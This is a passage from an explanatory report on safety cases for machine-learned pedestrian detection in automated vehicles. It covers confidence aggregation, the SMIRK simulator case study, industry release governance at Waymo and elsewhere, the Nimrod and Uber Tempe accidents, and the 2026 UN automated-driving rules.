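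They also found that an average can hide one weak claim among many strong ones. If thirteen of the fourteen concerns have 99% confidence and the last has 10%, the average is still 93%. The result also depends on how people divide up the argument. If each concern has 95% confidence, the product is 63% for the nine Bosch concerns of 2020 and 49% for the fourteen of 2024, although much of the difference comes from describing the same problems in more detail. Deleting one of the fourteen concerns raises the product to 51%, so a team could increase its calculated confidence by ignoring a problem.

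Graydon and Holloway's more basic objection is that they knew of little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. The techniques' inventors usually offered one example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a comparison with past cases.

Bloomfield and Rushby replied in 2025 that most of the methods fail because they use probability where they should use logic. They propose that reviewers first decide whether every claim is true and every step sufficient, and calculate confidence only for arguments that pass. A claim with 10% confidence would be rejected before the calculation. They also choose the formula according to how the claims are related, and multiply the result by the confidence in the side-claim. In the hazard example, 99.9% confidence in the list then gives 89.9% confidence in safety, 85% gives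 76.5%, and 0.01% gives almost none.

Bloomfield and Rushby have also withdrawn their earlier advice. In 2024 they recommended multiplying confidences and summing doubts, but they now reserve both methods for special cases, such as a chain in which each step depends on the one before. For example, Barrett and colleagues wanted to show that a company would take a dangerous AI system offline within a week. The company had to detect a new kind of attack (48% confidence), then revise its safety case (81%), then shut the system down (56%). Bloomfield and Rushby consider the product of these confidences, about 22%, exactly right here.

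The reply deals well with the extreme examples but less well with ordinary ones. Reviewers might accept a claim as true at 80% confidence, and averaging fourteen claims would then largely hide that one's weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby say that their calculation can expose such weak claims, but it can do so only if someone checks the separate figures as well as the total. Answering Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples also doesn't provide the controlled trials that they found missing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls the calculation of confidence "very much a research topic" and says that many teams will probably just judge their confidence "adequate" once they have dealt with the defeaters.

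### How much confidence the decision needs

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a calculation that connects argument confidence to the vehicle's risk:

risk = P(argument is right) × risk if right + P(argument is wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose the manufacturer of the invented taxi fleet doesn't know the fleet's true death rate, and has only an argument that it is 0.6 per 100 million miles, against 1.09 for human drivers. Suppose also that the rate would be 3 if the argument is wrong. The fleet then matches human drivers on average if the manufacturer is 80% confident in its argument. At 49% confidence, the expected rate is 1.8. If a wrong argument would mean 10 deaths per 100 million miles, the manufacturer needs 95% confidence to match human drivers.

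The "risk if wrong" is the hardest figure to estimate, because it concerns problems that the team believes it doesn't have. But the team can reduce it without identifying those problems. A second sensing channel, a lower top speed or a small initial fleet limits the harm if the argument is wrong, so the team needs less confidence to make the same decision. A manufacturer that can't raise its confidence from 80% to 95% may find it easier to reduce the number of deaths a mistake would cause.

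## Testing the method on a published safety case

Few safety cases for learned functions are open to outsiders. To provide one, a group of Swedish companies and research institutes built SMIRK, an emergency braking system that stops for pedestrians and exists only in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents its safety case, which follows the six AMLAS stages and contains 34 items of evidence. The code, images and test reports are public, so readers can recalculate the results, some of which look less favourable than the paper's summary suggests.

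### One pedestrian on an empty road

SMIRK brakes for pedestrians while a human driver does the rest of the driving. A radar tracks objects ahead and calculates the time to a collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their speed and direction. If that time is less than four seconds, a neural network searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether the object resembles the network's training data, and a few fixed rules exclude impossibilities such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes at full power only if the object passes every check.

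The monitor can therefore prevent braking but never cause it. If the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor doesn't examine the image at all.

Borg and colleagues kept the ODD very small so that they could finish the case. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings and open fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The requirements don't cover people sitting or lying on the road.

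All the images come from the simulator ESI Pro-SiVIC. The team used eight human figures and put each through 616 scenarios, varying the speed, direction and distance. Another 100 scenarios show a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder, which stand for everything the car should not brake for. The team divided the figures and shapes among three datasets:

| Dataset | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
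| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, businessman | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Businesswoman, child, construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

No figure appears in two datasets, which is stricter than keeping the frames of each video together in one dataset. Engineers from a partner company that had not developed the network led the verification.

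The detector is YOLOv5s, a small version of a widely used open-source network. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. Having trained only on the development images, it should reconstruct unfamiliar objects less accurately:

reconstruction error = average of (original pixel − reconstructed pixel)²

The monitor rejects the object if this error exceeds 0.004. The team chose that threshold because the monitor then rejected about as many validation images as there were unfamiliar objects in the set. The monitor could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at distances under 10 metres, so the team switched it off at that range. Once rejected, an object stays rejected, whatever later frames show.

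### Requirements and results

The verification set contains 208,884 images, 97% of them with a pedestrian. The table compares the main requirements with the results.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
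| Sequences of five frames with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK easily met two further requirements. The largest error in a pedestrian's position was 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds to process, against a limit of 100.

The detector alone produced twice as many false detections as the limit allows. Borg and colleagues report this and treat it as a reason for having the monitor, which rejected every cube and pyramid. But the monitor also rejected real pedestrians. Within 80 metres, it removed 307 false detections and added 2,762 misses, or nine misses for each false detection removed.

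The last row of the table contains a discrepancy. The written requirement allows the system to miss the pedestrian in more than one frame in at most 1% of five-frame sequences. The results section raises this limit to 3% without explanation. SMIRK's result of 2.3% meets only the higher limit. The discrepancy remains in the peer-reviewed journal version.

The percentages also depend on the mix of images. The paper divides both found and missed pedestrians by all images, including those with nobody in them. In the images with a pedestrian, the complete system found 98.0% of pedestrians within 80 metres and missed 3.4% within 50 metres. The effect on false detections is much larger. The detector on its own reported a pedestrian in about 5% of the images that contained none, but these false detections amount to 0.21% of all images. The team could have met the limit by adding more images of pedestrians.

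### The construction worker

Borg and colleagues also report results for parts of the verification set, which they call slices. The percentages here count only images with a pedestrian.

| Slice | Missed by the detector | Missed with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians, at any distance | 4,255 (2.1%) | 7,017 (3.5%) |
| Closer than 50 m | 165 (0.2%) | 2,927 (3.4%) |
| From 50 to 80 m | 45 (0.1%) | 45 (0.1%) |
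| Running | 716 (1.3%) | 1,882 (3.3%) |
| Walking | 3,538 (2.4%) | 5,134 (3.5%) |
| Partly outside the picture | 165 (16.0%) | 226 (21.9%) |
| Women (the businesswoman) | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Men (the construction worker) | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Children (one boy) | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |

The paper identifies the child as the hardest figure to detect and shows that he still meets the requirements. Nearly all missed detections of the child occur beyond 80 metres, where he fills only a few pixels and the requirements no longer apply.

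The construction worker is a more serious problem. With the monitor, the system missed him 2,600 times instead of 54, and all the additional misses occurred within 50 metres. If he appears at that range as often as the other two figures, the system missed him in about 9% of the images, or 8% by the paper's counting method. Both estimates exceed the 7% limit. The average across all three figures stays at 3.2% because the system rarely missed the other two.

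Another requirement is that the system must identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance. The monitor learned what a person looks like from three figures in casual or business dress, so it may have treated work clothes as unfamiliar. A rejected object also stays rejected, so if the monitor wrongly rejects the worker in the first frame, the car won't brake for him on that approach, even if the monitor would have accepted him a tenth of a second later.

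Borg and colleagues don't discuss this result. Readers can find it only because the paper includes such detailed figures. A manufacturer that reported only the four averages would have hidden it.

### From a hazard to a passed test

Tracing the 7% limit on missed pedestrians through the safety case shows how often its authors had to rely on judgement.

1. **Hazard.** At a workshop, the team identified two dangers: missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something else. It judged a missed pedestrian easy to control, because the driver can still brake, and ghost braking almost impossible to control. This assumes that drivers stay attentive when they have an automatic brake.
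2. **Trigger.** The limit of four seconds comes from an earlier research system. The team checked it against braking distances, so this step has a calculation behind it. At 70 km/h the car covers 78 metres in that time.
3. **Threshold.** The team adapted many of its requirements from Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. It credits the idea of limiting misses to earlier work by Henriksson, but gives no calculation for the 7%. The matching figure of 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance.
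4. **Counting.** After some discussion, the team decided that a detection counts if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least 0.5. It applied the 7% to the average over all figures, which let the construction worker through.
5. **Test data.** The team decided which figures to hold back for verification. It based the overall mix of men, women and children on fatal accidents in Sweden, then raised the share of women for fairness.
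6. **Verdict.** The independent testers concluded that the system met every requirement. After the tests of the whole car, three of the authors met online and agreed that it had passed those too.

No step starts from an accepted number of accidents. The limit for misses is 70 times the limit for false detections, and the main support for this difference is the first step's judgement that a driver can make up for a miss. The same limits would be very hard to defend for a car without an attentive driver.

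### What "safe" means in the title

In *SMIRK*, Socha, Borg and Henriksson call their safety case complete for a restricted ODD. They claim that the learned component meets its requirements within that ODD, in the simulator, and they assume that these requirements are the right ones. RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains the code, notes that the case also assumes compliance with ISO 26262. RISE forbids any use of SMIRK in a real vehicle. Calling the case complete is fair if that means every branch of the argument ends in evidence or a stated assumption.

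The tests of the whole simulated car add less support than their results suggest. The team used pairwise testing to reduce 2,430 possible combinations to 25 scenarios. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, and the car hit the pedestrian at almost full speed. The test still counts as passed, because the requirement is to brake. The team then repeated the scenarios with small random changes. The construction worker appeared in eight of these runs, and the car braked for him each time. Even if it failed to brake in 9% of independent approaches to him, it would have a 47% chance of passing all eight.

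Borg and colleagues acknowledge the simulator's limits. Apart from moving clouds, the scenery barely varies, and objects appear only when scripted. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and all five shapes share a simpler one. A real country road has bushes, posts, bins and animals, and a real camera adds noise, glare and dirt. In earlier work, Borg and colleagues also got considerably different results from two simulators on very similar scenarios. They expect the requirements to carry over to a real car, but say the data and the deployment evidence would change the most.

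Another gap is in detecting when the car has left its ODD. The monitor at first examined the whole picture and showed promise at recognising nightfall and heavy fog, but it couldn't tell the simple shapes from people because the background dominated the result. The team therefore restricted it to the area around the detected object. The paper describes no separate check that the car is still inside its ODD.

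Several defeaters remain open:

| Defeater | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| The monitor rejects people whose clothes differ from those in training | A limit for each figure, and tests with many new figures |
| The system breaks the five-frame rule as written | A justification for the 3%, or a better monitor |
| The 7% limit may allow too many accidents | A calculation from an acceptance criterion |
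| Drivers may rely on the brake and react late | Studies of drivers using such a system |
| The network or monitor may fail on real images | Tests with the real camera on a closed track, then on roads |
| Real objects may look more like people than cubes do | Recordings of ordinary roadside objects |

More simulated images of the same eight figures would not help with any of these. The verification set's 202,712 pictures of pedestrians show only three people, and the monitor had trouble with one of them.

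Borg and colleagues suggest extending the ODD, moving SMIRK to other simulators and testing it against deliberate attacks, which they left out. They also found it hard to show who stands behind a safety case, because the industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability. The team therefore removed most traces of who had contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens the work.

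### KI Absicherung

KI Absicherung ("AI assurance"), a much larger German project, also used pedestrian detection as its example. The German car industry association initiated the project, and Volkswagen led it. The project page, *KI Absicherung*, lists 24 partners from industry and research and a budget of €41 million. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) describes the example as detecting pedestrians in single camera or lidar frames, with a safety case for a specific ODD. Single frames can't show whether a detector misses the same person several times in a row, which SMIRK's five-frame rule tests.

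The project aimed to build a rigorous, verifiable chain of argument that could support the release of learned functions. *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI* (Blank, Hüger and colleagues, 2022) describes the approach as finding a network's insufficiencies, making them measurable and mitigating them. When the project ended in June 2022, Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* described the project's core result as an industry consensus on how to build a safety argument from evidence. The partners also developed test methods and planned to contribute the results to the committee preparing ISO/PAS 8800.

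Agreement on how to build an argument is useful, especially among competitors who might otherwise each defend a different approach, but it is not a finished argument that a particular detector is safe enough. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes a later project that is again developing an assurance method for pedestrian detection and evaluating it in three increasingly complex use cases. The German partners evidently thought the method itself still needed work.

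## Deciding on release inside the company

Three of SMIRK's developers approved it in an online meeting, which was enough for a system that exists only in a simulator. In a car company, different people usually train the network, design the vehicle and sign the release, so the decision to release depends on what each group tells the next.

### What the network team has to pass upward

According to Hawkins, under ISO/PAS 8800 the network team has to report to the engineers of the encompassing system any requirements that the network doesn't fully meet, or meets for only part of its possible inputs. The team also has to record each known weakness and the conditions in which it appears.

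The duty exists because the network team controls only some of the remedies. Suppose its sign detector meets its limit in light haze but not in thicker fog. The team can collect foggy images and retrain the network, but it can't add a map of stop signs, lower the car's top speed or keep the car off the road in fog, and one of these may be the only measure that works. The team also can't judge alone how much the weakness matters, because that depends on how often the car drives in fog and what its other sensors detect.

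SMIRK shows how much the wording of such a report matters. Vehicle engineers who learned only that SMIRK's average miss rate was within the limit would have no reason to act. If they also knew how much more often the system missed the construction worker, they could ask for more varied training data or a second sensing channel.

Information is easier to lose when the network comes from a supplier. ISO 26262 requires the carmaker and the supplier to agree on who does which safety work and what they exchange. But the supplier may sell the same detector to several carmakers without knowing every vehicle's ODD, and the carmaker may never see the training data. The supplier also has a commercial reason to keep its list of the detector's weaknesses short.

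| Who | Can decide | Has to pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Network team | Retraining, new data, a different network | Unmet requirements and the conditions in which they fail |
| System safety engineers | More sensors, a lower speed, a narrower ODD | Risk that remains after these measures |
| Supplier | Changes to the part it sells | Known weaknesses and the limits of its tests |
| Carmaker's project team | Whether the part suits this vehicle | The safety case, with its open doubts |
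| Independent assessor | Whether to recommend release | Conditions or reasons for rejection |
| Release board | Whether, where and how widely to release | Instructions for the rollout |

### Who may say no

ISO 26262 sets how independent the people who check safety work must be, based on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). The ASIL runs from A to D and rises with the danger a malfunction would pose.

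| Grade | Who carries out the check |
|---|---|
| I0 | The check is only recommended; if it takes place, someone other than the author does it |
| I1 | Someone other than the author |
| I2 | Someone outside the team who doesn't report to the same direct superior |
| I3 | Someone independent of the responsible department in management, resources and release authority |

The most comprehensive check is the functional safety assessment. The standard doesn't require it at ASIL A, and sets the assessor's independence level at I0 for ASIL B, I2 for C and I3 for D. Even at I3, the assessor can come from another department of the same company. The assessor recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. After a rejection, the company has to correct the problems and repeat the assessment.

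ISO 21448 covers most of a perception network's mistakes and ends in a similar recommendation. Reviewers consider whether the validation was sufficient and the residual risk meets the acceptance criteria, then recommend accepting, conditionally accepting or rejecting the release. A condition could be that the car stays on lit streets until the team finishes testing on dark ones.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, applies to the safety case itself. It requires an independent assessment, but the assessor can be an employee who is independent enough of the project. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) notes that UL 4600 sets a minimum list of topics and leaves the form of the argument open. An assessor therefore has to check that every topic appears and judge whether the argument is credible.

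None of the three standards gives the release decision to the assessor. A board that released a car after a rejection couldn't claim to have followed the standard, but the assessor would have no power to stop it. The effect of a rejection therefore depends on the company's own rules. An assessor who reports directly to the board, and whom the board can overrule only in writing, is in a much stronger position than one whose budget comes from the project.

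### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has published the most detailed account of such a decision. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve acceptance criteria for new releases of the company's driving software. They cover both how the car drives and how well the company has done its work. The table covers the main areas.

| Area | What Waymo examines |
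|---|---|
| System safety, verification and validation | Whether teams completed the planned work, and how rigorously |
| Collision avoidance tests | Whether the software does at least as well as a model of an attentive human driver, for each group of scenarios and road users |
| Simulated deployment | How the software performs in simulated driving, compared with benchmarks |
| High-severity situations | Coverage of foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury, the rate at which new ones appear, and performance in them |
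| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible harm from each bug, and whether the company has dealt with every bug in scope |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour; any risk still above "very low" after mitigation needs separate review and approval |
| Field safety | New hazards on the road, and whether to suspend all or part of the service |

A practical way to deal with unknown conditions is to track how often testers find new types of dangerous situation. If they still find several every week, many more probably remain. A falling rate is more reassuring, provided the testers are looking just as hard and in equally varied places.

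Waymo divides the decision among three groups. Each evaluation method has an owner, who proposes performance targets and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and management leaders reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board makes the final decision and is accountable for the whole process. The targets go through the same three groups in the same order before each evaluation cycle begins, so the company can't simply choose a target after seeing the results.

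The people who write Waymo's safety case are independent of those who run the methods. According to the 2023 paper, certified safety experts lead the writing, the owners of the methods check that the descriptions are accurate, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This should help expose weaknesses that a method's owner has stopped noticing. But all of them work for Waymo, so they share an interest in the service going ahead.

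The Safety Board also decides how the release takes place. It can exclude denser fog from the ODD, introduce the software in stages, cap the fleet's mileage and allow fewer miles in cities where the software is less proven. The invented fleet of 10,000 taxis shows what a cap can achieve. The fleet covers about 38 million miles in four weeks. If a faulty release caused 3 deaths per 100 million miles, the expected numbers of deaths in that time would be:

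whole fleet: 38 million × 3 / 100 million ≈ 1.1

100 taxis: 0.38 million × 3 / 100 million ≈ 0.01

Starting with 100 taxis cuts the expected harm a hundredfold. But 380,000 miles are far too few to reveal a higher death rate, so the company has to watch for more frequent events, such as minor collisions. The rollout will expose the fault only if the fault also causes some of these more frequent events.

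### When the indicators disagree

A release can do well on most criteria but miss its target on one. Favarò and colleagues explain that none of Waymo's criteria takes precedence and that a release doesn't have to pass them in any formal order. The company combines the results in a qualitative judgement of residual risk. A single event can still block a release or restrict a service already on the road, and both have happened.

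There is a good statistical reason to avoid an automatic veto for every criterion. Suppose a release really is good enough, but random variation in the tests gives it a 5% chance of missing each target. If the twelve results are independent, the chance of missing at least one is:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

An automatic veto would block almost half of all good releases. Loosening every target would avoid this but let more bad releases through.

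A committee that makes an overall judgement can explain away the one result that matters. Suppose a new release handles ordinary traffic better than the old one but reacts too late to children who run into the road. Meeting the eleven other targets doesn't make up for this, because they measure other things. The steering committee has to work out whether the release missed the target by chance or because of a real fault, and more tests of the same situation would help it decide.

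A company can make this harder to abuse by deciding in advance what has to happen when each kind of target is missed. For example, a missed target for ride comfort might need only an explanation, while a missed target for pedestrian collisions would require new tests by a different team. The minutes should also record who disagreed and why.

Waymo also uses data from earlier releases if it is still relevant to the new one. That is sensible when only a small part of the software has changed. After a large change, millions of safe miles with the old version may be weak evidence that the new one is safe. Someone has to judge how much the change matters, and a development team under pressure to launch has a reason to understate it.

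### What outsiders can check

Waymo publishes its criteria without the numerical targets. For example, the 2025 paper says the high-severity criterion gives priority to groups of situations above a frequency of "X%". Favarò and colleagues present the method for building the safety case but don't publish the case itself. Outsiders can therefore see who makes the decision, but can't check whether a particular release met its targets or how the board dealt with any missed targets.

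An outside audit can fill part of the gap. CleanTechnica's *Safety Audit of Waymo Comes to Some Surprising Findings Not* (2025) reports that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, audited the programme in which Waymo's staff advise cars remotely. The auditors spent several days on site and confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices match an industry guide. The audit is useful evidence about the staff and their training, but it doesn't cover the perception network or the decision to release new software.

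Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, publishes a different part of its reasoning. Its Safety Case Framework, first published in 2021, starts from the claim that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicle drives proficiently, stays safe when something fails, keeps improving, copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, and comes from a trustworthy company. Readers can trace these claims downward and look for a missing one, as in the truck example at the start. Waymo's papers instead let readers examine how the company reaches a decision. Neither company publishes the full evidence with its framework, so readers can't recalculate the results as they can with SMIRK.

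Waymo's crash figures provide a later check on its release decisions. If the board regularly approved bad releases, the pattern would probably appear in those figures. But the figures can't show whether a particular approval was well founded or just lucky.

### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can go through several organisations and still confirm what everyone already believed. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) investigated the loss for the British government. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a project team at the defence ministry had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

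The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, calls it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks from a hot-air duct and the refuelling equipment, and so prevented the loss of the aircraft. The loss is therefore a strong warning about how people prepare safety cases, but weaker evidence against using them at all.

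In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed what had gone wrong. The documents were too long and obscure, the ministry routinely outsourced them to industry, the people who operated the aircraft had too little say, and auditors checked only the process. He called the result "paper safety" and had earlier recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". The new name changes the author's task from declaring the aircraft safe to listing what could destroy it, though it won't change anyone's incentives.

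The 30 years of flying resemble the mileage of a driverless fleet. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* summarises the review's point that Challenger and Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform that exploded in 1988, could both have looked safe the day before their disasters to anyone judging only by past incidents. A long record is good evidence about frequent failures, but a team that takes it as proof of safety will stop looking for rare ones.

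The Nimrod safety case failed despite having an independent adviser. An assessor who only checks that the team followed the agreed steps can approve a thorough process even if nobody examined the right duct. For a perception network, the assessor therefore needs the images the network got wrong as well as the test report, and enough time to look for patterns the team has overlooked.

### The test car in Tempe

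Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when no one at a company is responsible for assessing the risks as a whole. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber was testing the car with an operator on board, so the decision that went wrong was to test on public roads. Companies have to make the same kind of judgement before a commercial release.

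According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's automated driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the classification changed, the system treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. The software also could not account for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing.

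The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait for one second if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 0.71 g, or about 7 m/s². The wait gave the system time to dismiss a false alarm and the operator time to react. After that second, the car would brake at its limit only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Uber hadn't designed it to brake just to make the impact less severe.

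A rough calculation shows the cost of that choice. A car travelling at 20 m/s, or 45 mph, covers 24 metres in 1.2 seconds. If it brakes at 7 m/s² over that distance, its remaining speed is:

√(20² − 2 × 7 × 24) = 8 m/s ≈ 18 mph

The car actually hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The calculation leaves out any delay in the brakes, so the impact speed would have been somewhat higher than 18 mph, but still much lower than 39.

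Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, because their radar might interfere with Uber's. About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew from two operators to one. The remaining operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme. Both changes had practical reasons, but they made the car more dependent on the protection that remained.

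The company already had evidence of both dangers. Its operators regularly encountered people crossing outside marked crossings, and it trained operators for this. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Yet supervisors rarely checked the videos from the operator-facing cameras. The NTSB found that the company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also managed safety, so the same person was responsible for running the tests and questioning them.

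The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight were among the contributing factors. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions".

Uber then set up a separate safety department under an experienced manager and made its operational safety and training teams independent of development and testing. It brought back the second operator and Volvo's emergency braking, and let any employee ask for testing to stop. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. This result is Uber's own and covers a single scene. The organisational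 changes may matter more, because they also apply to dangers nobody has thought to simulate.

### Leveson's objection and the case for hostile reviewers

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An author who has to show that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is, and the reviewer then starts from the same argument. In the mailing-list exchange *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) quotes a summary of Leveson's view that a regulator falls into the mindset of the people presenting the evidence and stops acting as their adversary.

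Ladkin, a computer scientist, doubted that the bias was so serious. He asked why it wasn't a serious problem among the engineers who check aircraft designs on behalf of the American aviation regulator, many of whom work for the manufacturers. His comparison is less convincing now, because after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, a congressional inquiry criticised conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who did this work.

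Another post on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), points out that a system can be safe even if the argument for it is seriously flawed, but a release board has little besides the argument to go on. According to the post, Leveson claims that people reach a wrong verdict of "safe" more easily with a safety case than when they check off prescribed measures. That alternative is hard to apply to neural networks, because ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't prescribe any measures with numerical limits.

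Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who favour safety cases, reject some criticisms of them, such as the claim that teams only ever write a safety case at the end of development. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk that deserves attention.

The most useful reply is to give reviewers the opposite task. Leveson (2016), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, herself argues that such work should try to show that a system is unsafe. Suppose a board is 80% confident in a release before the review. A friendly reviewer approves 95% of good releases and 90% of bad ones. After an approval, the board's confidence should be:

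(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90) ≈ 81%

The review has added almost nothing. A hostile reviewer approves only 80% of good releases, but also only 20% of bad ones:

(0.8 × 0.80) / (0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20) ≈ 94%

The hostile reviewer delays one good release in five, which may allow accidents that the new software would have prevented. But the reviewer's approval gives the board useful information about whether a release is good.

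Waymo has adopted part of this idea. Its safety case uses tables instead of tree diagrams, with columns for each argument's limitations and counter-arguments. Favarò and colleagues added these columns in response to Leveson's criticism. Whoever writes an argument has to name alternatives to their approach and explain why they rejected them. This makes objections harder to ignore, but the writer still chooses which ones to include and gives the final answer to each.

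A stricter company would let the reviewer write that column and would close an objection only with the reviewer's agreement. It would also judge reviewers by the faults they find, including faults that delay a launch. The board could still accept an open objection as a residual doubt, but only under its own name.

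## What public authorities check and decide

In Europe and many other markets, a company needs approval from a public authority as well as its own release board before it can sell a type of driverless car. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body that sets vehicle rules, adopted the first global rules for the public authority's decision. It adopted two documents because countries belong to different treaties, but both have the same technical basis.

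UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty that the EU, Japan and South Korea apply. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that such a regulation binds the countries that apply it and that those countries recognise one another's approvals. UN Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, China and Canada. The GTR is a template, and each country decides whether to turn it into national law.

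Both documents cover systems that do all the driving within their ODD. This includes level 3 cars, according to Inside Global Tech. UN papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an online archive of vehicle rules, support this reading because they discuss the regulation's provisions for a "fallback user" who takes over when the system prompts them to. electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the scope more narrowly, as typically level 4 and above, where the car doesn't rely on a person to take over.

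A separate United Nations rule, Regulation No. 171, covers driver assistance systems, which steer and brake while the driver remains responsible and watches the road at all times. A manufacturer could put the same pedestrian detector in a supervised car and a driverless one. The safety case for the supervised car can rely on the driver to correct some of the detector's mistakes, as SMIRK's did, but the safety case for the driverless car can't.

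### Two dates for entry into force

In July 2026, both electrive and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Regulation 185 would enter into force in about a month.

The legal notice implies a later date for entry into force, about 30 January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the 1958 treaty of the draft regulation on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force when the six months end. It won't apply in a country that objects or gives notice that it doesn't intend to apply it on that date.

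No car can therefore hold an approval under Regulation 185 in October 2026. GTR 26 follows a different procedure. According to a notice from NHTSA (2026), the American road safety agency, the forum's vote establishes a GTR, and each country in the 1998 treaty should then start a process to put some or all of it into national law. A country that finds it can't do so has to explain why in writing. The June vote established GTR 26 but did not change what anyone may sell.

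### What the manufacturer has to submit

Both documents require a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. According to *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), the case must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and does not create unreasonable risk for the people in the car or other road users. These requirements apply to normal driving, critical situations and failures.

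An amendment prepared two weeks before the vote, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools used to produce their evidence. The table lists the main parts of the file and what an assessor could look for when a perception network is involved.

| Part of the file | What the manufacturer has to supply | What to look for with a perception network |
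|---|---|---|
| ODD | Roads, weather, speeds and areas in which the system works | Test data from all these conditions |
| System and safety concept | How the system drives, and how it responds to failures, for example through redundancy or by switching off a function | What compensates for a missed object |
| Scenarios | Reasonably foreseeable normal, critical and failure situations | How the team searched for situations it had not thought of |
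| Tests | Results from simulation, test tracks and roads | Failures that appear in only one of the three |
| Simulation tools | Their scope and limitations | Evidence that a simulated fog bank affects the network as real fog does |
| Safety management system | How the company finds, assesses and reduces risks | Who received bad test results, and what they did |
| Monitoring plan | How the company will watch the cars in service | Whether it would notice missed objects |

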